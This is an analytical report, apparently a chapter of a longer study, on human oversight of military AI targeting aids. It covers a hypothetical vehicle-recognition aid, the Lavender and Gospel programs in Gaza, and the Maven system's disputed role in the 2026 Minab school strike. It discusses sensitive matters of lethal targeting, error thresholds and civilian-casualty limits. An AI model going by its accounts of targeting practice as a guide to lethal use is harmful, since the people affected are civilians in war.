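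Approval does not expire after a set period, but a project must repeat its ethical risk assessment if a material change in its scope or outputs suggests that the risk has changed. It must also re-examine human control when the context of use changes, and someone must take a system out of use if it behaves unacceptably. Users must monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", but the directive leaves the rate to them. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, warns that a system can pass its tests and fail six months into service as conditions change, and that the monitoring duty does not yet translate into concrete contract terms.

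The vehicle aid's approval should therefore expire after a set period, perhaps a year. It should lapse earlier if the army changes the software, the camera or the region of use, or if errors exceed an agreed limit. A fixed end date helps because gradual changes may not trigger a review until someone notices them.

### Permitted use and the division of work

The project can now define the aid's permitted use. The aid may suggest "tracked armoured vehicle", "wheeled armoured vehicle", "truck", "civilian car or van" or "not recognised". It may do so only in daylight, with one type of camera, at up to 1,500 metres, and in a region similar to those in its test data. Headquarters may attack on the basis of a label only if a source that does not depend on the same software supports it. A second drone with the same aid would not count because it could make the same error, just as two Patriot radars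 could agree on a ghost track.

The region where the aid is used matters even if its recognition and mislabelling rates are the same everywhere. Suppose it recognises 95 per cent of armoured vehicles and mislabels 2 per cent of civilian ones as armoured. Near the front, where 500 of 1,000 vehicles are armoured, it produces 475 correct "armoured" labels and 10 false ones. In a town where only 20 of 1,000 are armoured, it produces 19 correct labels and about 20 false ones. An "armoured" label is therefore wrong about one time in 50 at the front and about half the time in the town, so approval for one place should not cover the other.

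The division of work could look like this:

| Task | Aid | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find vehicles | Marks possible vehicles | Crew also searches unmarked areas |
| Identify the type | Suggests a label | Crew judges first, then decides |
| Decide whose vehicle it is | No role | Crew uses markings, location and other reports |
| Report it | Fills in the time and position | Crew checks and sends the report |
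| Decide whether to attack | No role | Commander needs another source |

For any digital aid that gives advice, JSP 936 recommends identifying the operator's other sources of information to show how much influence the advice may have. Here the crew might have binoculars, the unlabelled video and reports from nearby units. At night or far from the drone, the crew might have only the video, and the label would then have much more influence than the table indicates.

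### What the crew sees and has to do

A compulsory first judgement makes the crew look at the vehicle before the aid can influence them. This can reduce over-reliance, though people may stick to their first answer, as in the aircraft survey. It also takes time, and a hurried crew may enter anything to reveal the label. The aid should require a judgement on every vehicle the crew selects for a report. If it required one only after detecting something armoured, the request would reveal the answer.

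A percentage next to the label can hide some of the uncertainty. A program trained only to recognise tanks, trucks and cars may give a 98 per cent probability that a combine harvester is a tank, because "truck" and "car" fit even less well. Devitt and colleagues therefore want an aid to show both how likely its label is to be right and whether its training covered that type of object. They think nobody has yet solved the problem of showing several kinds of uncertainty without overloading people. Among the experiments already described, the best support for showing uncertainty comes from the one in which physicians did better with traffic-light ratings of each recommendation. For the crew, "likely", "unsure" and "not recognised" may be enough, if they are taught how often a label rated "likely" is wrong.

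A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 670 metres in a minute, so a label based on old data may point to an empty road or a different car. This arithmetic is the case for showing the age of the data, but testers would still have to find out whether crews notice the warning. The *Vincennes* crew had the correct altitude on a small text display and still got it wrong. Fading each label and removing it after ten seconds would probably work better than adding another number to the screen.

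Devitt and colleagues warn that some explanations make people less sceptical, and the experiments with Israeli soldiers did not establish whether source data improved their judgement. JSP 936 accepts that explaining an individual output may be impossible and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. But a crew cannot tell from overall test results whether a particular label is wrong. If the aid labels a vehicle as a tank, it could show an enlarged image of the vehicle beside pictures of the two most likely types, instead of a sentence explaining the label. This would give the crew something to compare, much as the information aid did for its users in the sensor-to-shooter experiment.

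A forced check has to involve more than a click, since reminders and orders to check made little difference to the students Skitka studied. The system could require the crew to mark the turret or tracks on the image, or select "cannot see", before reporting an armoured vehicle. This may make them look at the image, although they could learn to mark the same spot every time. People correct fewer AI errors when correcting them takes extra effort, so rejecting a label should take no more steps than accepting it.

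Checks also take time. If a careful check takes 20 seconds, an operator with nothing else to do can check three vehicles a minute, but one who spends half the time flying the drone can check only three every two minutes. When a convoy of ten arrives, the aid should keep unchecked labels out of the report, or the crew will have to approve them in bulk. The limit on how many vehicles an operator has to check should be based on trials in which the operator flies the drone as usual.

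Finally, the system should log the crew's first judgement, the label, its displayed certainty, the age of the image, the final decision and the time it took. Participants in the Australian workshop wanted to "rewind" a decision after a bad outcome, as investigators did with the *Vincennes* tapes. A log can also reveal a pattern of mistakes, though it does not prevent the first one. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong and crews override only 5 per cent of them all, crews are accepting at least half of the wrong labels, even if every override is correct. To find the true error rate, someone has to check a sample of vehicles by other means. Commanders also have to avoid punishing crews for overrides, or crews will stop making them.

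### Hazards and the assurance case

The hazard analysis connects each danger to a control and to evidence that the control works:

| Hazard | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The aid labels a bus as a troop carrier | First judgement, forced check and second source | Error rates for civilian vehicles, and crews' responses to seeded errors |
| The aid misses a camouflaged vehicle | Crew searches unmarked areas | Trials with vehicles the aid fails to mark |
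| A new type of vehicle appears | "Not recognised" label | Tests with types left out of the training data |
| The video freezes | Labels fade and disappear | Trials with deliberate delays |
| An update introduces new errors | Approval lapses until retesting | Results on old and new test cases |

An assurance case uses this evidence to argue that the system is acceptable for its stated use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for American defence, describes a case organised around explicit claims and kept up to date while the system is in service. For the vehicle aid, the main claim could be that crews with the aid report vehicle types more accurately than crews without it, and do not report more civilian vehicles as armoured.

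That claim depends on several smaller ones, each of which needs its own evidence. The aid must perform as stated in the permitted conditions and give a warning outside them, crews must catch enough of its errors, and headquarters must respect the limits on using its labels.

JSP 936 allows developers to argue that an AI is no riskier than the person or technology it replaces. That argument could mislead for an aid that labels vehicles for a crew, because the aid does not replace the crew. The aid may label vehicles better than an unaided crew does and still make the crew's reports worse if its members stop looking for themselves.

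Auditors can disagree even about a complete assurance case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on discussions about certifying industrial machines, identifies a need for objective criteria so that different auditors reach the same verdict. The vehicle project can reduce this disagreement by setting a pass mark before the trial. For example, crews might have to correct at least seven in ten wrong labels and reject no more than one in 50 correct ones. If 900 of 1,000 labels were right, a crew that only just passed would correct 70 of the 100 wrong labels and reject 18 of the correct ones. Someone would still have to judge whether the 30 uncorrected errors were acceptable, which depends on how many could lead to an attack.

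### Whether the paperwork changes anything

A sceptic could object that these methods record good intentions without changing how people build or use a system. In the Australian sample entry, "Stakeholder #1" has finished 50 per cent of the work on bias, which shows how easily a project can fill in a form without describing the danger. A developer could also write "human in the loop" in an entry on control without ever finding out whether the human catches errors.

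Britain's experience gives the objection some support. The cover note to JSP 936 describes much of the directive as an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. In its 2025 review, the UK Ministry of Defence said its adoption of responsible AI was at a "formative stage" and that a shortage of qualified staff was the biggest challenge. The review draws on statements from the ministry's own organisations. It describes new procedures and training but does not report whether they made any system safer.

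Guidance is improving. The ministry's Defence AI Centre published a handbook for practitioners in 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. But *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a June 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, examines continuing difficulties in applying the directive, and a summary on PulseAugur suggests that assurance methods need further development.

Defenders can reply that the methods name someone who has to act and require evidence that others can challenge. Devitt and colleagues present this as the purpose of their tools. In the Patriot case, testers had reportedly seen the classification fault. A rule like Australia's would have required an officer to accept that fault in writing and pass on the warning. This might not have saved the Tornado's crew, but it would have been harder for everyone to assume that someone else was dealing with the problem.

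Naming a person can also put the blame in the wrong place. Devitt and colleagues cite the idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the operator takes the blame for the failure of a much larger system. The European Defence Agency says an operator traumatised by such a failure may be a "second victim", and wants the whole organisation to share responsibility. The person who approved an overloaded display for the vehicle aid should answer for that choice, even if a crew member sent the wrong report.

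The reply to the sceptic is strongest when a bad result can stop a project. Suppose trial crews miss six wrong labels in ten. If the project agreed its pass mark in advance and the accountable officer can withhold approval, the designers have to improve the aid or the army has to restrict its use. Without either safeguard, crews will get the aid even if the completed forms describe the fault accurately.

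## Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence officers used two programs to help find targets in the Gaza Strip. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender reportedly rates people by how likely they are to be militants. According to officers who used it, the military measured Lavender's error rate, decided it was acceptable, and then stopped requiring them to check most of the program's output. The military denies this.

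Most of the public evidence comes from people who spoke anonymously. Six intelligence officers described Lavender to the reporter Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) used the same six accounts, so it does not independently confirm them. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, drew on accounts from more than a dozen people. For *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times team interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. The Israel Defense Forces give their own account in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), last updated in October 2026.

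### What the two programs do

Gospel combines data from separate sources and suggests objects that may have a military use. Dwoskin reports that its image recognition could find tiny changes in years of satellite footage, such as signs of a buried rocket launcher, cutting a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each suggestion before a senior officer adds it to the "target bank", a store of approved targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the machine generated 100 a day.

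Journalists' sources and the IDF disagree about what Lavender does. According to +972 Magazine's sources, it learns the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, looks for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people, and gives almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Dwoskin's sources also describe a score, which rises if someone shares a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changes address. In its reply to The Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

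Kingsley, too, describes Lavender as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. The descriptions are compatible if a program does the scoring and the database holds the results. Some evidence for scoring also comes from inside the military. In a 2023 lecture, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described ranking people by how similar they were to known militants and setting a threshold for attack, though +972 Magazine does not report that he named Lavender.

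### From data to a strike

+972 Magazine's sources describe the following path for suspected junior militants early in the war:

1. Lavender rates people using surveillance data.
2. Officers set a threshold, and people who score above it become potential targets.
3. An officer checks that the person is a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings.
4. Tracking software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, alerts officers when he enters his family's home.
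5. Officers compare the expected number of civilian deaths with a fixed limit.
6. Aircraft bomb the house, usually with an unguided bomb.

The sources said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people at its peak. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. From then on, officers were in effect asked to treat a name from Lavender as an order. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

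The IDF describes a different process, in which an analyst must independently examine every suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. The IDF says that neither program can be the sole basis for a target, and that commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

### Twenty seconds and 10 per cent

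Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. If 10 per cent of the names are wrong, 3,700 people on the list should not be there. These figures only illustrate the scale, because the list kept changing, a name on it did not always lead to a strike, and nobody has shown that every name got the same check.

Lack of time does not fully explain such short checks. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. If they split 37,000 checks evenly, each soldier would spend 41 minutes in total at 20 seconds per check, or about six hours at three minutes per check. The soldiers also had to vet Gospel's suggestions, but they still had time to spend three minutes on each name.

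What the officers checked mattered more than how long they took. One of the officers said the most common mistake was that a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. An officer who listens only for a male voice cannot catch this, even with 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds. So in the formula for team accuracy, R is zero for every man Lavender marks by mistake.

The 10 per cent error rate is uncertain. If staff checked 300 names and found 270 correct, the true accuracy was probably between 86 and 93 per cent, which means roughly 2,600 to 5,100 wrong names in 37,000. A larger problem is what counted as correct. One source said that Lavender's training data included civil defence workers under the label "Hamas operative", which made the system more likely to mark civilians with similar patterns of communication.

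The size of the list also suggests a loose definition. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 names were right, the list contained 33,300 militants, but The Guardian gives pre-war estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 for Hamas's military wing. The estimates are rough, and Islamic Jihad's fighters may account for some of the difference. If these don't explain the gap, many of the "correct" names belonged to people who worked for Hamas but did not fight for it.

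### Lowering the threshold

One officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". If the ratings are any good, people with lower scores are less likely to be militants, so lowering the threshold adds names and usually raises the share of errors. The following figures are invented:

| Threshold | People marked | Marked by mistake | Errors in the whole list | Errors among the names just added |
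|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 5% |
| Medium | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 15% |
| Low | 30,000 | 6,000 | 20% | 40% |

If testers took their sample at the medium threshold, they would report an error rate of 10 per cent. But once officers have worked through those names and the threshold drops, 40 per cent of the new names are wrong. An accuracy figure therefore applies only to the threshold used in the test.

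Whoever sets the threshold also decides how much weight a wrongful death gets. Under the k/(k + 1) rule for strikes, acting on a 90 per cent chance of being right makes sense only if killing the wrong man is less than nine times as bad as missing a junior militant. For the names added at the low threshold, where the chance is 60 per cent, killing the wrong man must be less than one and a half times as bad. This calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else in the house.

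### How far the accounts conflict

In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues conclude that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. As evidence, they cite Dwoskin's article, which reports that vetting a target took from three minutes to five hours.

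The same article also supports much of what +972 Magazine reported. According to Dwoskin, the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender, but lowered the requirement to one at the start of the war. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirmation, and at certain times the target only had to be male. Kingsley also found that practice varied. Some officers confirmed that a man was a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing, while three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough.

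The 20-second check therefore probably happened in some units some of the time, and is probably misleading as a description of the whole campaign. Kahn and colleagues' claims about command have stronger support, because +972 Magazine's own sources say that the military authorised reliance on Lavender and knew its error rate.

The IDF told The New York Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. To do that, the superiors would have had to know how the target was identified. A former senior official told Dwoskin that reports to senior commanders did not distinguish between findings from algorithms and findings from human sources. If target files also left this out, a commander could approve a strike without knowing that nobody had checked the name.

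+972 Magazine's account is inconsistent about timing. One source said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but others said that approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, note that without privileged access it is difficult to identify the role such a system played in a particular use of force.

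### Bias, orders and policy

Officers may have trusted Lavender too much, and critics often attribute the deaths to this automation bias. The testimony also describes at least two other problems. Officers may have had orders that left them nothing to decide, and commanders may have accepted very high civilian losses even when the target was correct.

An officer who approves a name shows automation bias only if he or she could have checked and rejected it. Shereshevsky objects that writers often assume this bias in targeting without evidence, and his team's experiment on approving strikes found no evidence of it. But the participants were free to refuse a strike, so the experiment cannot show how officers behave when they have to accept the software's output.

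If officers had to treat each name as an order, their attitude to the software hardly mattered, because even a sceptical officer would have confirmed that the target was a man and passed him on. Kahn and colleagues generally attribute over-reliance to human error, but make an exception for procedures that tell operators to follow recommendations without critical thought.

The policy on civilian harm caused deaths even when the target was correctly identified. According to Kingsley, an order issued on the afternoon of 7 October let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars the limit had rarely reached 10. The IDF acknowledges that its rules changed but maintains that its methods were lawful.

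Suppose 1,000 air strikes each kill five bystanders, and 100 of the strikes target the wrong man. The strikes kill 5,100 civilians: 5,000 bystanders and 100 men whom officers mistook for militants. Perfect identification would prevent the 100 mistaken strikes and save 600 people. If officers instead made the same 100 mistakes but chose weapons and times of attack that killed only one bystander per strike, they would save 4,000.

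A limit on civilian deaths also depends on knowing who is in the building. Kingsley reports that officers routinely estimated the number of people inside from phone use across a neighbourhood, assuming that each building had emptied at the same rate as the area around it. In November 2023 the military struck a house in Gaza City while aiming for a tunnel. Sixteen people had lived in the house before the war. If nine in ten residents of the area had left, this method would have given an estimate of one or two people inside. Two survivors counted 52 people inside, of whom at least 42 died. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

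Each explanation calls for different evidence and a different remedy:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Officers had time, contrary evidence and permission to reject a name, but approved it | Training, clearer displays and tests with seeded errors |
| Ordered procedure | Instructions told officers to accept names, and careful and careless officers approved almost equally many | Orders that require independent evidence and allow refusal |
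| Policy on civilian harm | Officers expected many civilian deaths in strikes on correctly identified militants | Lower limits, better estimates, and other weapons or times of attack |

Some of this evidence may exist. Dwoskin reports that an analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it. If the software logged those clicks, investigators could find out whether officers who were allowed to look did so. They could also compare approval rates. If the rates differed mainly between units with strict and lax rules, the rules were probably responsible. If they differed widely among officers in the same unit with similar cases, individual judgement mattered more.

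Changes in the limits offer another test. On 5 November 2023, commanders began requiring special permission for strikes that endangered more than 10 civilians when the target was a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. If deaths per strike fell after that date while officers identified targets in the same way, that would point to policy as the cause of the fall. The comparison would be imperfect, because the military was also starting to save ammunition and many residents had already fled.

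The published testimony points more to orders and policy than to bias among individual officers. Commanders may also have relied too much on Lavender, since one officer said that the checks shrank once it seemed to be "getting it right" most of the time. But commanders who knew the error rate may have understood the software well enough and decided that the wrongful deaths were acceptable, and training officers to be more sceptical would not change that decision.

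The software still matters under this explanation, because a permissive policy kills more people when there are more targets to apply it to. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI also made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Shereshevsky's larger worry is that armies will strike far more targets without breaking the law. One remedy he discusses is to presume a software-assisted strike illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed level. He leaves open whether an army so hostile to its enemy would have destroyed much less without the software.

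These remedies cannot work well unless someone measures the results. Eleven officers told The New York Times that even the military's reviews of past strikes rarely tried to establish how many civilians had died. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting Lavender while it was in use. An officer who approved the wrong man might therefore never find out, and Lavender could repeat the same error with others.

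## Maven and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American missile strike on a school in Minab, in the south of the country, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The strike resulted from an error in a military database, which still listed the building as part of a base at least ten years after it had become a school. This was a simpler error than those reported for Lavender, which came from how it interpreted surveillance data. American officers were choosing targets with the help of a decision aid called the Maven Smart System, but whether it recommended the school is still disputed.

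### How Maven shortens targeting

Maven, a product of the American company Palantir, analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. According to Air Force Times, Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike.

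*When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) sets out the six phases of targeting in American doctrine. The commander sets objectives, staff develop and rank targets, and they work out which weapons would suit each one. The commander then decides and assigns forces, the forces plan and carry out the mission, and staff assess the result. Maven's reported uses fall mainly in the second and third phases, where it saves staff from collecting data system by system and writing every ranking by hand. But in the second phase staff must also confirm that each target is still what the record lists it as, and ranking targets faster does not speed up that check.

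Maven's developers took the 2003 invasion of Iraq as their benchmark. Roughly 2,000 people worked on targeting then, according to East Post, and an often-quoted finding from before the Iran war is that about 20 people using Maven could match their output. That is a hundredfold gain in output per person, but it does not show that 20 people would catch as many mistakes. If each group produced 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, the larger group would have two people for each target, while the smaller would have one person for every 50. That person would have about 14 minutes per target for everything the software does not do, including checking.

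In Iran, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* gives nearly 2,000 for the first four days, while The Wall Street Journal reported more than 3,000 for the "first days". According to Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a formal status meant to secure its funding.

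### The school and the strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that a wall separating the school from the compound went up between 2013 and 2016. They also show separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). The school had a website and was active on social media, and public mapping data showed its civilian use.

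The first American and Israeli strikes hit Iran at 9.45 a.m. local time. The provincial governor said that the attack on the school came an hour later, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran. Video, munitions experts and the US military's preliminary inquiry contradict this, as Orenstein notes, and point to an American Tomahawk cruise missile, a weapon Iran is not known to possess.

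Orenstein describes three missiles. After the first, the school telephoned parents to say that children had survived and were sheltering inside, and two more hit before rescuers could reach them. Associated Press (2026) more cautiously reports "at least one" American missile. If there were three, investigators need to find out whether anyone looked at the results of the first before the others arrived, or whether planners had programmed them all in advance.

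Nobody has published a final count of the dead. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted at least 156, while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the mission's figure as 157. The lower figure fits the mission's total of at least 178 deaths in two strikes, because the other strike, on a sports complex in Lamerd, killed 22.

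Other totals are higher. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, cited that reported figure in March (OHCHR, *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk*, 2026). Iranian health officials reported more than 165 dead and nearly 100 wounded, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead. Around 120 of the dead are estimated to have been children. Völkerrechtsblog puts the number of schoolgirls killed at 165 or more, but this looks like the total for everyone who died.

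### The UN's findings and the American response

The UN mission, a group of independent experts who report to the UN Human Rights Council, reported in September 2026 that it had found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from the strike on the compound next door.

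Forces can deliberately aim at a building without knowing that it is a school, and the mission could make that finding without showing that they knew. It found that the United States had acted with "recklessness" and that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission also cited civil society organisations that thought the most likely explanation was failed verification, including reliance on outdated intelligence.

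Lawyers disagree about whether such a failure can be a war crime. In March, Orenstein argued that an error rooted in an old database entry falls well short of a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, because the statute requires intent and knowledge. He thought a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law was more realistic. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues instead that a gross failure to verify a target can itself be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness, and that the failure here was so obvious that the planners must at least have accepted the risk. Which view fits better depends on what those planners had seen.

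The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told an interviewer that the military was still investigating and that "we never target civilians". Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Yet an official told Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately of a strike on the school site. The White House and State Department rejected the UN report in September. In the replies that Associated Press quotes, they criticise the Human Rights Council and Iran but do not explain how the school became a target.

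### What officials told reporters

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the findings are known only from officials who spoke to journalists. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported from such accounts that the inquiry had found a chain of failures. Chennamkulath lists them as outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

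The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises an earlier Los Angeles Times report on how the classification survived. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

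That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs it, is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system. The US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The problem extended beyond Iran. In the mid-2010s, some American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least three years after the wall went up and the same year the analyst noticed the changes. A newer photograph might therefore not have been enough, because someone still had to check whether it matched the label.

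The New York Times and CNN both reported that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Their agreement is limited evidence, because they may have spoken to the same officials, and an official at Central Command has a motive to blame another agency's data. But the satellite images and the school's own website support the central point independently of any official, since they show that the building had been a school for years. No such public evidence supports the story of the 2019 note.

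### Maven's disputed part

According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. At a conference in October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that AI had helped with the targeting but that a person had made the final decision. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself.

All of these statements could be true, because a person could have approved the strike whether or not Maven proposed it. Petraeus was also describing his belief, not the inquiry's findings. More than 120 members of Congress have asked whether Maven was involved in identifying the school, according to Peoples Dispatch's *Kill chain*.

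Reports conflict more directly about Claude's role. The Decoder writes that Claude, operating within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in target selection. Maven could have taken the school from the database without using Claude.

Maven may have identified the site through its own analysis, or taken it from an existing target list and ranked it. Alternatively, officers may have chosen the site themselves and used Maven only to prepare the strike. The system's logs, if they exist, should show how the site was chosen. The remedy depends on this, because changing how Maven identifies buildings would achieve little if officers had supplied the target.

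Even if people created the error, Maven could have made it harder to notice. Orenstein suggests that the software may have "laundered" the old classification into the strike plan with "a false aura of analytical confidence". A ranking by strategic importance could do this because people can easily mistake it for a ranking by certainty. A real naval headquarters belongs near the top of a target list, but any site classified as one will appear there whether someone confirmed the classification last week or ten years ago, unless the program ranks old entries lower.

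No one has established what the approving officers saw, including whether their file showed the date of the image, the playground or a recommendation from Maven. American doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

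### Old data, speed and missing staff

The outdated record is the best-supported cause of the strike, and such errors can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had relied on an outdated map. The Minab record was also wrong long before the war. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the programme that produced Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He said targeting was a profession that had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

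Speed is only part of the explanation. The missile hit a fixed building an hour into the campaign, so planners had almost certainly chosen the target before the war began. They did not have to decide within a minute, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did, and the building would not move while they checked it. But they had to prepare a very long list of targets, and Bloomberg's sources included compressed timelines among the failures. If one entry in 500 is out of date in the way the Minab entry was, a list of 50 targets has about a one in ten chance of containing such an error, and a list of 1,000 will contain two on average.

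The Pentagon had also cut the staff most likely to look for civilians. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that a strategy launched in 2022 called for mapping where civilians were in real time before an attack, but the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. By July 2026, Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). At 15 minutes per target, ten people sharing a list of 1,000 targets equally would need 25 hours each, while one person would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks.

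Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the past year. Some of them had worked on it, so they are not neutral, and nobody can show that the programme's staff would have checked this building. The database entry had been wrong for years before the cuts, so the cuts cannot explain how the error arose. But they removed people who might have found the school through their work, since it had its own website.

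Over-reliance on Maven is the hardest cause to assess, because the public has seen neither Maven's error rate nor the officers' files. An officer working without Maven could have approved the same strike from the same database entry.

### An error that approval does not catch

Orenstein says that targeting officers, military lawyers and the commander share responsibility for verifying an American target. This protects civilians only if at least one of them uses evidence that does not come from the original record. Reviewers who all read the same entry can repeat the same error, much as two Patriot radars could both show the same ghost track. Orenstein says the legal review would not have exposed the error if the lawyer had started from the old classification.

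R is close to zero here, as it was for the men Lavender marked by mistake. More time with the file would not raise it, so the officer has to look outside the file. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a hearing in September made a similar objection to relying on approval alone.

There is a strong case for an outside check even when a database is very accurate. Suppose 99.5 per cent of its entries are right and striking a school is 1,000 times as bad as failing to hit one minor building. The k/(k + 1) rule, with k = 1,000, then requires 99.9 per cent certainty before a strike, so a database entry alone is not enough. For a fixed target, a recent image and a public map can supply the missing evidence in a few minutes, and the delay does almost no military harm.

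Staff had reviewed the Minab building several times, so a "last reviewed" date in its file could have been recent even though the label was old and wrong. The date of the newest evidence, with a short description of that evidence, would be more useful. Planners could then keep any target off the strike list until someone had compared its label with a recent image.

An introduction to Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, raises the question of why Iran would put a school beside a military facility. That choice exposed the children to danger from any strike on the compound. But if the UN mission is right that the missile was aimed at the school itself, a correct record would have removed it as an aim point.

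### Rechecking targets with more AI

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also receive more open-source information, and Central Command has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

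These changes address the right weakness, but a second machine check is useful only to the extent that it fails in different cases from the first. Testers could measure this by taking 100 sites whose use has changed, leaving the old labels in place, and running both checks. If each check misses 20 sites and the misses are independent, only about 4 sites will get past both. But if the checks share a source, they may both miss the same 18, and the second will catch only 2 of the 20 that the first missed.

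The new check therefore needs evidence from outside the database. A program that rereads the database entry will repeat the error, while one that examines a recent satellite image may not. Some experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public maps such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a comparison would probably have caught the error at Minab. It would work less well in places that few people have mapped, and an enemy could protect a barracks by labelling it a school.

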